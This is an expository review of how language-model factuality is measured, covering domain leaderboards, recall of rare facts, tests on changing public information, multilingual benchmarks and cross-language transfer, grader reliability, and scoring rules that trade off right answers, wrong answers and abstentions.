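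| Health | Grok 4 |
| Science, engineering and mathematics | Grok 4 |

Claude 4.1 Opus also had the highest net score overall, so choosing a model by overall rank would have missed the leader in three of the six domains. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. A model can lead a domain on net score by answering more questions correctly or by declining to answer more often when its confidence is low.

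Comparisons on single topics are less reliable. If 6,000 questions were spread evenly over 42 topics, each topic would have about 143, and the margin of error on a model's accuracy in that topic would be about eight points. A reported gain of five points in one topic may therefore be noise.

The table is useful as evidence that leaders vary by field, but not for choosing a model now. On version 1.1 of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The best score when the original version launched was 4.8. Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, at 68%, so the most accurate model is again not the one with the highest net score.

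### Common and rare facts

Within any subject, some facts are much better known than others, and models will score lower on a test with more obscure facts. Outsiders can't count how often a fact appears in a commercial model's training data, so researchers have to estimate its popularity another way. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used the number of visits to the Wikipedia page that contains the fact. This measure is rough, since an obscure detail about a famous singer counts as popular if it is on her page.

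Researchers tested thirteen models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions on each, to find out whether models fail on rare facts because they never stored them or because they can't retrieve them. One example fact is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

To test whether the model had encoded, or stored, a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words. In one task it had to complete the sentence, and in the other it had to answer a question. They counted the fact as encoded if the model got at least one of these tasks right in more than half of its gradable attempts. To test recall, they removed the text and used four questions. Two followed the direction of the source, such as which club the band played at, and two reversed it, such as which band played at the club. They counted a fact as known only if the model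 passed all four.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but they couldn't recall 25 to 33% of them when they had to answer immediately. Leading models were only a few percentage points more likely to have stored popular facts than rare ones, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have usually stored the rare facts they get wrong but have trouble recalling them. Earlier researchers had often taken these errors as a sign that models hadn't memorised the facts.

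Part of the difference between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would pass at least one of two tasks 99% of the time, but all of four tasks only 66% of the time. A large gap would therefore appear even if the recall questions were no harder. In practice, a model's results on the same fact are related, which reduces this effect, but requiring four passes will still exaggerate differences between popular and rare facts.

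Letting models generate intermediate text before the final answer provides better evidence. It recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, and it helped most with rare facts and reverse questions. The model receives no new information during this step, so it must already have stored the fact or something from which it could infer it.

A low score on obscure questions is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, at least for facts in Wikipedia. Training could also raise a score by making stored facts easier to recall, without adding new ones. Comparisons of a model before and after factuality training need to use the same thinking setting, because a gain from extra thinking could be mistaken for an effect of training.

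### Facts that change

SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric exclude questions whose answers change over time, so they leave out many facts that people act on, such as benefit rates, registration deadlines and who holds an office.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, is testing chatbots on questions of this kind. Its project page, Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, describes a plan to ask the same questions every day and publish the results in full. The first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, came out in October 2026 and covers ten weeks and 22 questions, from simple facts to contested matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers annotated the responses by hand against reference answers, using five criteria:

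- **Factuality** covers whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- **Transparency** covers sources, uncertainty and the line between fact and opinion.
- **Timeliness** covers whether the information is current and whether the chatbot recognises that its knowledge may be out of date.
- **Consistency** covers whether the answer stays materially the same from day to day and when the wording of the question changes.
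- **Civic responsibility** covers balance on democratic questions and whether the answer spreads misinformation.

The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central false claims behind the most sensitive ones. They mainly erred by presenting old information as current and by treating rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it. The second fault would be easy to miss on a test with one-line answers, because the rule is correct in one part of the UK and the answer only leaves out where it applies.

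*Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and describes several of their errors. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Some answers from Gemini and Claude gave the weekly asylum support rate as £8.86, which the government had replaced with £9.95 in June 2025. When asked about England's last major football trophy, several models correctly gave the 2025 women's European Championship on some days but answered 2022 on others.

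Gemini made a different kind of mistake when asked how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. It subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and got 12,210, which wrongly included the arrivals on 1 August. A search engine could fix DeepSeek's mistake, which looks like outdated knowledge, but not Gemini's, because Gemini already had current figures and used them incorrectly.

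Asking the questions daily catches errors that a single test would miss, but it doesn't broaden the range of subjects. Twenty-two questions are too few to rank chatbots on public information in general. Full Fact plans further reports over the next year.

CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark from Britain's Open Data Institute, also covers public services. The ODI found very high variance in every model it tested, with a long tail of unreliable responses. An average score doesn't show these responses, but they matter to someone asking about Capital Gains Tax. When the researchers gave models example answers to follow, the responses became shorter and less accurate, so shorter answers don't always contain fewer errors. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, smaller models often matched large closed ones at lower cost.

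In a study before the 2026 US midterm elections, accuracy varied more between chatbots than between types of question. Researchers working for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, put voters' questions to seven chatbots and search assistants. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

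Anthropic objected that the researchers had run part of the study through its API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the API with the public website and found similar results. The objection matters because voters use the website, which includes any search tools and election notices the company has added to the model.

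## Factual questions in languages other than English

Almost all the questions described so far are in English, and a good score on them is weak evidence of how accurately a model answers in Korean or Hindi. A model may never have learned facts that matter mainly to Korean speakers, such as which South Korean university first connected to the internet. Researchers call this local knowledge.

A model may also learn a fact from text in one language and be unable to recall it in another. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. A model that names him when asked in German may name someone else when asked in English. Carrying a fact from one language to another is called transfer.

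A model that answers a question wrongly in Korean may lack the fact, or it may have the fact but be unable to recall it in Korean. To tell which, researchers need the same question in at least two languages, and they need to know which language the fact is most often written about in. Many languages still have few tests of any kind. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, introduces an Arabic benchmark, SimpleQA-Verified-Ar, because Arabic lacked reliable resources for measuring factuality.

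### Translating English questions

The simplest way to build a test in another language is to translate an English one. Every language then gets the same questions, so none has an easier set, but the subject matter still comes from the English test. Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) point out in *KoSimpleQA* that many of SimpleQA's questions are rooted in English-speaking cultures, so a Korean translation would be a poor test of a model trained mainly on Korean text.

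*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), a benchmark built at Meta, has 500 questions on local topics in each of 31 languages, plus translations of the English questions into the other 30. GPT-4o's score in a given language differed by up to 22 points between the local questions and the translated English ones. These differences went in both directions and largely cancelled out across languages, and the ranking of the eleven models stayed the same. A translated test may therefore be good enough for ranking multilingual models, but it isn't a reliable way to find which languages a model handles badly.

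Translation also adds errors. Hupkes and Bogoychev compared human translations with Google Translate's, and every model scored lower on average with the machine translations. The loss ranged from 2% to 34% of the model's score on the human translations. They suspect that some of the machine-translated questions can't be answered.

An older multilingual test, MLAMA, inserts names into a fixed sentence template in each language. This can produce ungrammatical sentences in languages where names change their endings according to their grammatical role. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) compared these templates with automatic translations of whole sentences in nine languages, and found that grammar and word choice affected how many facts a Llama 2 model recalled. Some apparent gaps in a model's knowledge may therefore result from badly worded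 questions.

Names are difficult even for a careful translator, because some languages respell foreign names in their own script and others keep the Latin letters. *XHotpotQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions that take several steps, uses a model to check its translated answers. The model must not penalise a name that the target language normally keeps in Latin script, but it must give an answer left in English at most 10 points out of 100. It therefore has to tell names that should stay unchanged from names the translator missed. Units cause similar trouble, because if a translator changes miles to kilometres in the question, the reference answer has to change too.

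### Writing new questions

Native speakers can instead write questions about what people in their own country know or look up. KoSimpleQA, from the Korean internet company Naver and Seoul National University, has 938 questions on subjects ranging from traditional holidays to television variety shows. Its rules, including the difficulty filter, largely follow SimpleQA's.

Annotators at two crowdsourcing companies had to pass a test to get the job. They wrote 1,501 questions and checked each other's work, which eliminated 338. Researchers then removed another 226 for faults such as ambiguous wording and answers that change over time. In total, these checks eliminated more than a third of the questions.

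Ko and colleagues tested only open models of up to 70 billion parameters. Naver's HyperCLOVA X SEED 14B did best, with 31.6% correct, twice the 15.6% of Llama 3.1 70B, a model five times its size. On the English SimpleQA, Llama ranked first and the Naver model eighth. Naver's lead on its own benchmark calls for some suspicion. However, another Korean model, Kanana 1.5 8B, also did well, with 27.7%, and the difficulty filter included a Naver model, which should have worked against Naver if it had any effect. A more likely explanation is that the Korean models were trained on a larger share of Korean text, though developers rarely publish those figures.

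Hupkes and Bogoychev's ranking of eleven models didn't change when they switched to local questions, probably because all eleven were marketed as multilingual. KoSimpleQA includes models built for Korean, which a translated test is most likely to underrate.

Native speakers can also check questions instead of writing them. For *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024), a team at Alibaba had a language model generate 10,000 questions with answers from sources such as Wikipedia. The team discarded those that four strong models all answered correctly, which left about 6,310. Automatic checks, some using search results, removed 2,840 more. Two people then researched each remaining question, and a third settled disagreements. About 3,000 questions were kept.

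Only 323 of those questions are about Chinese culture, but the models rank differently on them. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest overall accuracy, at 63.8%, compared with 61.9% for Doubao-pro-32k, a Chinese model. On Chinese culture alone, Doubao's F1 score was 61.8 and o1-preview's was 45.7. Doubao would have ranked first overall if a moderately larger share of the questions had been about Chinese culture.

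Writing new questions for each language also makes it hard to compare languages. GPT-4o answered 59% of Chinese SimpleQA correctly and 38% of the English original, but this doesn't mean it knows more in Chinese, because the questions are different. In MultiLoKo, native speakers of each language wrote questions from popular Wikipedia pages on local topics, and two other people had to arrive at the same answer. Even so, the models' second-best language was Tagalog, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog questions were easier. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best average, 34.4%, and its best and worst languages were nearly 35 points apart, but an unknown part of that gap comes from differences between the questions.

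Bengali was the 26th easiest of the 31 languages when the models answered its local questions in Bengali, but the 4th easiest when they answered English translations of the same questions. This suggests that the models' weak Bengali was a bigger problem than the difficulty of the questions.

### Using pages that exist in one language

Neither method shows where a model learned a fact. If a model correctly answers a question about the Nile in Thai, it may have learned the answer from Thai text rather than transferred it from another language. Goldman and colleagues at Google therefore looked for Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of twelve languages. They sampled 100 articles per language, each with at least 100 views in 2023, and had Gemini write a question from the opening sentences of each.

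Human annotators removed questions about general knowledge and added context that a foreign reader would need. For example, a Hebrew question about the television series *Survivor* had to specify the Israeli version. The team then machine-translated each question into the other eleven languages, and annotators corrected the translations. The set has 384 questions, each in twelve languages, for a total of 4,608 versions.

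Facts like these have few sources. SimpleQA required support from two web domains, but Goldman and colleagues describe no check against a second source, so a mistake in the Wikipedia article could become the reference answer. The lack of a Wikipedia article is also imperfect evidence that the training data lacks a fact. For example, English pages about German dubbing could well mention Meister. To test whether the results depended on obscure topics, the team built a second set of 964 questions from much more popular pages, each missing from at least one of the twelve Wikipedias. The scores were similar.

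*Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests models on local and global facts with 2,147 questions in nine languages. The local questions come from Wikipedia articles with no linked counterpart in any other language, and the global ones from the articles with the most counterparts. GPT-4o's average F1 was 90 on global facts and 38 on local ones.

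That 52-point gap exists partly because the global facts are better known. One global question asks which continent the Nile flows through, while a local one asks which city contains a particular Vietnamese commune. A fairer comparison would use local and global facts that people read about equally often. GPT-4o also wrote, translated and graded the questions, which may have helped its score. It led on the local questions by nearly seven points, though DeepSeek R1 beat it 52 to 24 in Chinese.

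### Measuring agreement between two languages

Suppose researchers put 100 questions on German topics to a model, once in German and once in English, with these invented results:

| | Right in English | Not right in English | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in German | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Not right in German | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

If the model answers the Brad Pitt question with "Tobias Meister" in German and with another actor's name in English, that question is one of the 18. The model's accuracy is 40% in German and 30% in English. Hupkes and Bogoychev measure agreement by dividing the questions answered correctly in both languages by those answered correctly in at least one:

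agreement = 22 / (22 + 18 + 8) = 46%

Goldman and colleagues calculate a transfer score by dividing the number of questions answered correctly in both languages by the number answered correctly in the source language, here German. The score would be 22/40, or 55%. Their overall score is the percentage of all questions that are answered correctly in both languages, here 22%.

The accuracies differ by ten points, but the model was right in only one of the two languages on 26 of the 100 questions. Agreement depends partly on accuracy. With 40 right answers in German and 30 in English, it could not exceed 30/40, or 75%, even if every question the model got right in English was also right in German. Repeating the same wrong answer in both languages doesn't raise any of these measures.

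The best average agreement in MultiLoKo was 46%, the same as the invented figure, and was shared by Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B. Gemini's accuracy on local questions was about six points higher in their original language than in English, and GPT-4o's was three points higher.

On ECLeKTic, Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall score, about 41%, and a transfer score of 65%. Dividing the overall score by the transfer score gives the share of questions it answered correctly in the source language, about 64%. GPT-4o had a slightly higher transfer score, 67%, but it answered fewer questions correctly in the source language, so its overall score was 39%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

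Facts transfer more easily between languages that share a script. Indonesian isn't related to German or Spanish, but it uses the Latin alphabet, and Gemini transferred facts between Indonesian and these two languages about as well as among the European ones. It transferred only 23.5% of facts from Portuguese to Japanese, though this figure is rough because it is based on at most 28 Portuguese questions.

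Goldman and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash various hints to find out where transfer fails:

| What the model received | Overall score |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 34.5 |
| Advice to use its knowledge in other languages | 35.3 |
| The name of the source language | 41.4 |
| The title of the source article | 47.4 |
| The source text, untranslated | 94.3 |

When given the source text in one language, the model could answer almost perfectly in another, so its main difficulty was recalling the fact. Giving the model the title is a less informative test because the title can reveal the answer, as it would for the question about Meister.

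### Different languages, different habits

The language of a question also affects how readily a model abstains. Ko and colleagues translated KoSimpleQA into English, had people verify the translation, and ran the models again. These are the results for three of them, in per cent:

| Model | Language | Correct | Not attempted | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X SEED 14B | Korean | 31.6 | 6.1 | 62.3 |
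| HyperCLOVA X SEED 14B | English | 8.5 | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Korean | 15.6 | 0.2 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | English | 27.2 | 40.5 | 32.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Korean | 28.3 | 0.0 | 71.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | English | 27.6 | 0.1 | 72.3 |

Llama seemed fairly cautious when tested in English, but in Korean it almost never declined to answer and was wrong 84% of the time. Its abstention rate in English varied considerably between runs, but the difference between the two languages was far larger than that variation.

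Letting the Naver model reason before answering raised its English accuracy from 8.5% to 15.3%, but its Korean accuracy by only 2.4 points. Reasoning seems to help more in a model's weaker language, as it also did for Qwen3 32B. But reasoning nearly eliminated the Naver model's English abstentions, and its wrong answers rose from 47% to 84%.

Users sometimes translate their questions into English, hoping for better answers. Jiang and colleagues found that this helped most models on global facts, but that models generally did better on local facts in the original language. Llama's results on the Korean questions are an exception, so the better language depends on the model as well as the subject.

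### Grading answers in other languages

MultiLoKo counts a response as correct only if it exactly matches one of the listed answers after some automatic cleanup, so it doesn't need a grader model. Annotators could add equivalents such as "four" for "4", but a list may miss a valid spelling of a foreign name, and a correct answer in a full sentence can be marked wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.8% on the English questions because its responses weren't in the expected form. Hupkes and Bogoychev excluded it from their transfer results, where it would have appeared far more accurate in other languages than in English.

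Grader models handle differences in spelling and phrasing better, but their reliability also varies by language. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested graders on the same answers in several languages and found their judgments inconsistent, with poor results in languages with little training text. Neither larger models nor multilingual training improved consistency. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) tested four graders in 27 languages and found that how well a model writes in a language doesn't predict how reliably it grades in that language.

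*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews studies that compared language-model graders with people. In one comparison, where graders scored single responses, agreement averaged 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it was notably lower for Bengali and Odia. Much of this research concerns open-ended responses, which are harder to grade than a name or date with a reference answer, so the figures shouldn't be applied directly to short fact questions.

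Even small differences in grader error between languages would distort a comparison. If a grader wrongly rejected 2% of correct answers in English and 10% in Odia, a model that was right half the time in both languages would score 49% in English and 45% in Odia.

Answers to short questions can also be misgraded. Ko and colleagues found that GPT-4o, using OpenAI's original grading instructions, often labelled gibberish and invented excuses as "not attempted" instead of "incorrect". On one model's responses, it agreed with human experts about 75% of the time when choosing between these two labels. Adding examples of these mistakes to the instructions raised agreement to 98%. Other benchmarks don't separate the two. The grader in *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), which covers Indian languages, returns only true or false, so an honest "I don't know" presumably counts as a wrong answer.

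Changing the task can make grading easier. ECLeKTic's grader receives a translation of the source text along with the question and response. In *SWORD* (2026), models label a statement as true, false or unsure, so grading requires almost no interpretation, but recognising a false statement is a different skill from recalling a fact.

Checking long answers for false passages requires a detector that works in each language, and such detectors are scarce. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) provides artificial training data for 215 languages, but tests models in only four: English, German, Danish and Icelandic. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025), ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš trained a detector on machine-translated examples and applied it to long answers in 30 languages. Models produced more hallucinated text in languages with more text online, but only because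 their answers were longer. The hallucinated share of an answer seemed unrelated to how much text the language has online.

This looks inconsistent with the large gaps on short questions. One possible reason is that a model can fill a long answer with facts it gets right, whereas a short question requires a specific fact that it may get wrong. A detector that misses more errors in less common languages would also hide a real gap. Ul Islam and colleagues checked their estimates against human annotation in five languages, all with plenty of training text, so the check can't rule this out.

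### Whether English factuality training carries over

Developers often train and test for factuality in English, so it matters whether the gains carry over to other languages. A direct test would be to train a model for factuality only in English, then compare it with the starting model on matched questions in other languages. No such test appears to have been published, though the literature is scattered and one may exist.

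The closest evidence comes from *CCL-XCoT* (2025), which fine-tuned models on English material from a specialist field and found that the training generalised poorly when the models answered questions in Chinese, Malay and Tamil. But this experiment taught models new subject matter. Factuality training may instead teach a model to abstain or to recall what it already knows, and either could transfer better than new facts.

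Llama's behaviour on KoSimpleQA suggests that abstention may not carry over from one language to another. Whatever training led it to decline 40% of the questions in English had almost no effect in Korean. Ko and colleagues caution that several causes could explain the difference, including how developers tuned the model for each language, and they had no earlier version of the model for comparison.

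Another option is to train directly for consistency across languages. *PolyFact* (2026) compares methods for this and tests them on 2,500 facts in twelve languages, including Swahili and Bengali. Its main test has four answer options and no option to abstain, so it measures whether a model picks the right fact in each language but not whether the model has learned when to say "I don't know".

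## Scoring right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

A test that lets a model say "I don't know" needs a rule for scoring that response. If it scores the same as a wrong answer, a model loses nothing by guessing. If the penalty for wrong answers is too large, the best strategy is to answer almost nothing. Benchmarks use different scoring rules, so the model that ranks first can change with the rule even when the responses are the same.

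### Five measures

Suppose a model responds to N questions, and a grader labels c responses correct, i wrong, m partly correct and a as abstentions, so that N = c + i + m + a. These are the usual ways to combine the counts:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | Correct answers as a share of all questions |
| Accuracy when attempted | c / (c + i) | Correct answers as a share of attempted questions |
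| F-score | 2c / (N + c + i) | Harmonic mean of the two accuracies |
| Hallucination rate | i / (m + i + a) | Wrong answers as a share of responses that were not correct |
| Net score | 100(c − i) / N | Correct minus wrong answers, per 100 questions |

Most short-answer benchmarks have no "partly correct" label, so m is zero, and the formulas for accuracy when attempted and the F-score assume this. AA-Omniscience has one. For a question on the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, and the grader should label "25" partly correct and "28.0" wrong.

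The harmonic mean of two numbers is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals:

F = 2 / ( N/c + (c + i)/c ) = 2c / (N + c + i)

The F-score lies closer to the smaller of the two numbers it combines, so a model can't score high by doing well on only one. Wei and colleagues, who chose it for SimpleQA, give the example of a model that attempts every question and gets 30% right, which gives it an F-score of 30%. A model that is right on 80% of its attempts gets the same F-score by answering only 19% of all questions correctly.

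The table uses Artificial Analysis's definition of hallucination rate. Other researchers use the term for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which gives a much lower figure.

The table compares three hypothetical models given the same 1,000 questions. Model A guesses at nearly everything, Model B answers half the questions, and Model C answers ten. The best result in each row is in bold.

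| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 400 | 10 |
| Wrong | 450 | 100 | 0 |
| Abstentions | 50 | 500 | 990 |
| Accuracy | **50%** | 40% | 1% |
| Accuracy when attempted | 52.6% | 80% | **100%** |
| F-score | 51.3% | **53.3%** | 2.0% |
| Hallucination rate | 90% | 16.7% | **0%** |
| Net score | 5 | **30** | 1 |

Model A has the highest accuracy, but almost half of its responses are false. Model C scores best on two measures although it is useless. Model B has the highest F-score and net score, but it leads by only two points on the first, compared with 25 on the second.

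Model C is an extreme case, but a similar model has led a real leaderboard. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on the earlier version of AA-Omniscience, at 1%. Jackson and colleagues listed GPT-6 Astra first on net score at the time, with 44. The 1% rate means that the small model hardly ever gave a wrong answer when it couldn't give a right one, but it doesn't show that the model knew much.

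A model's hallucination rate can rise even when it makes no new errors, because the denominator leaves out correct answers. Suppose Model B learned to correctly answer 100 questions that it used to decline. It would then have 500 correct answers, 100 wrong ones and 400 abstentions, and its hallucination rate would rise from 16.7% to 20%. The rate describes how a model behaves on questions it can't answer, so it should be reported with the model's accuracy.

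### When a guess pays

Whether a guess raises the expected score depends on p, the chance that the guess is right. Under accuracy, a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer scores zero, the same as abstaining, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

A penalty changes this. If a right answer is worth 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, the expected value of a guess is

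p − λ(1 − p)

which is positive when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). The net score sets λ at 1, so a guess pays when it is more likely right than wrong. With λ at 3, the model needs to be more than 75% sure, and with λ at 9, more than 90%.

The F-score also discourages some guesses, but fewer than it may seem. An extra attempt adds 1 to c + i whether it is right or wrong, and on average it adds p to c. The expected F-score with the guess is therefore

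2(c + p) / (N + c + i + 1)

If a model has c right answers and i wrong answers on N questions, answering one more question instead of abstaining raises its expected F-score when the chance of being right is greater than c/(N + c + i), which is half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 50% gains from any guess with more than a 25% chance of being right, and a model with an F-score of 20% gains from any guess with more than a 10% chance. Weak models therefore have the most to gain from wild guesses. The threshold never exceeds 50%, because no F-score exceeds 100%.

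When a model is scored on accuracy when attempted, a guess raises its expected score only if the chance of being right is above its current score, so the model scores highest by answering only the questions it is surest of. Replacing an abstention with a guess never improves a model's expected hallucination rate.

Models with nearly equal F-scores can differ widely in how often they answer wrongly. On SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues report F-scores of 28.3 for Claude Opus 4 and 28.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude attempted 35.5% of the questions and Gemini 96.9%. Of all questions, Claude answered about 16% wrongly and Gemini about 69%. Subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage right would give net scores of roughly +3 for Claude and −41 for Gemini.

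Wei and colleagues acknowledge the problem, crediting Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, with pointing it out. They suggest a penalty as the alternative but note that its size is somewhat arbitrary. It can decide the ranking. These are the scores of the three invented models, per 100 questions, under several penalties:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
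| 0 | **50** | 40 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | **30** | 1 |
| 3 | −85 | **10** | 1 |
| 9 | −355 | −50 | **1** |

Model A scores highest when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.29, Model B when it is between that and 3.9, and Model C when it is higher. Model B is right on 80% of its attempts, which is enough to lead if a wrong answer cancels one right answer but not if it cancels nine. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

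### o3 and GPT-5 on the same questions

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 show how much a small difference in accuracy can hide. Cheng and colleagues gave both models the closed-book questions of FACTS Parametric, with these results in per cent:

| Model | Accuracy | Abstentions | Accuracy when attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.0 | 1.9 | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 13.3 | 64.3 | 59.7 |

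o3's accuracy is 1.3 points higher than GPT-5's, which is within the margin of error of about two points on each figure. Responses that were neither right nor abstentions, nearly all of them wrong, make up about 41% of o3's total and 31% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 therefore gave about eight fewer wrong answers than o3 for each right answer it lost. A user would prefer o3 only if they considered a wrong answer less than an eighth as bad as a right answer is good.

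These figures don't show which model knows more, because GPT-5 might have guessed correctly on some of the questions it declined. Finding out would require comparing the models at the same attempt rate.

### Whether grading teaches models to guess

In a widely cited paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pre-training produces false statements and that later training fails to remove them partly because developers judge models by tests that reward guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

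The first half of the argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A language model can serve as the classifier if researchers count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

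share of false statements the model writes ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. δ is the difference between how often statements above the cut-off appear in the model's output and how often they appear in the training text, and ordinary pre-training tends to keep it small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small too, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, it will often state false ones, even if its training text contained no errors.

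Models therefore make more errors on facts that appear less often in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pre-trained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear so often that models rarely get them wrong.

Later training could teach a model to avoid these errors by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen enough because guessing scores better than abstaining under right-or-wrong grading. This is true for every model, including one with a search engine when the search doesn't settle the question. They compare it to an exam that gives no marks for blank answers.

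In "Why Language Models Hallucinate", Kalai et al. looked at ten prominent benchmarks covering science, mathematics, coding and following instructions. Nine graded responses as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a grader model scores responses from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still earn less than a fair response containing a false claim. Kalai et al. therefore doubt that a few new hallucination tests can change much, because a model that abstains would score better on those but worse on the many tests that developers advertise.

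OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, compares two models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard sorted by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although its net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong) would be −51, compared with −4 for the newer model.

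The claim about incentives is sound, and Kalai and colleagues themselves call its proof trivial. It is harder to show that these incentives are the main reason models keep guessing. That would take an experiment that trained or selected copies of one model under different scoring rules, and the paper contains none. OpenAI also released GPT-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy on SimpleQA, so developers don't always follow the incentive.

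Benchmarks may not be the only reason models guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about benchmarks but adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A reward model trained on their choices would then score a plausible made-up answer above an admission of ignorance. If this effect is strong, rewriting the benchmarks won't be enough, because the training reward will still encourage guessing.

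### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question. The model would be told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This penalty comes from rearranging the formula for the guessing threshold given above. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3 (the paper misprints it as 2), and 90% gives 9.

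If a test doesn't state its penalty for wrong answers, a model has to use a single level of caution, and the best level for one penalty is wrong for another. That is why the leader changed as the penalty rose in the example of Models A, B and C. If the test states the penalty, the same model can score best at every penalty by answering freely when it is low and abstaining more often when it is high. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. They also want developers to state the penalty in the instructions for established benchmarks, including coding tests such as SWE-bench, instead of building additional specialised ones.

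Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on SimpleQA in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version published in *Nature*. They compared each model's ordinary responses with its responses under a simple method for reducing false answers. The model answers twice, then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows scores out of 100, first with no mention of scoring in the question and then with the rule included.

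| Model and method | Not told: accuracy | Not told: net score | Told no penalty: accuracy | Told penalty of 1: net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 43 | 71 | 46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, two answers | 61 | 52 | 73 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 5 | 50 | 18 |
| GPT-5, two answers | 42 | 28 | 51 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 2 | 49 | 22 |
| Grok 4, two answers | 36 | 21 | 51 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 7 | 46 | 14 |
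| Claude Opus 4.5, two answers | 34 | 14 | 47 | 17 |

When the models didn't know the rule, comparing two answers lowered accuracy but raised the net score for all four. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method, even though it removed many more wrong answers than right ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed about ten right answers and nineteen wrong ones per 100 questions.

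When the models knew the scoring rule, the method helped in every case. The gains with no penalty are weaker evidence, though, because they came from a different method. A model gains nothing by abstaining when wrong answers aren't penalized, so Kalai and colleagues had it choose the better of its two answers instead. Those gains show that extra computation can raise accuracy a little, but not that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy.

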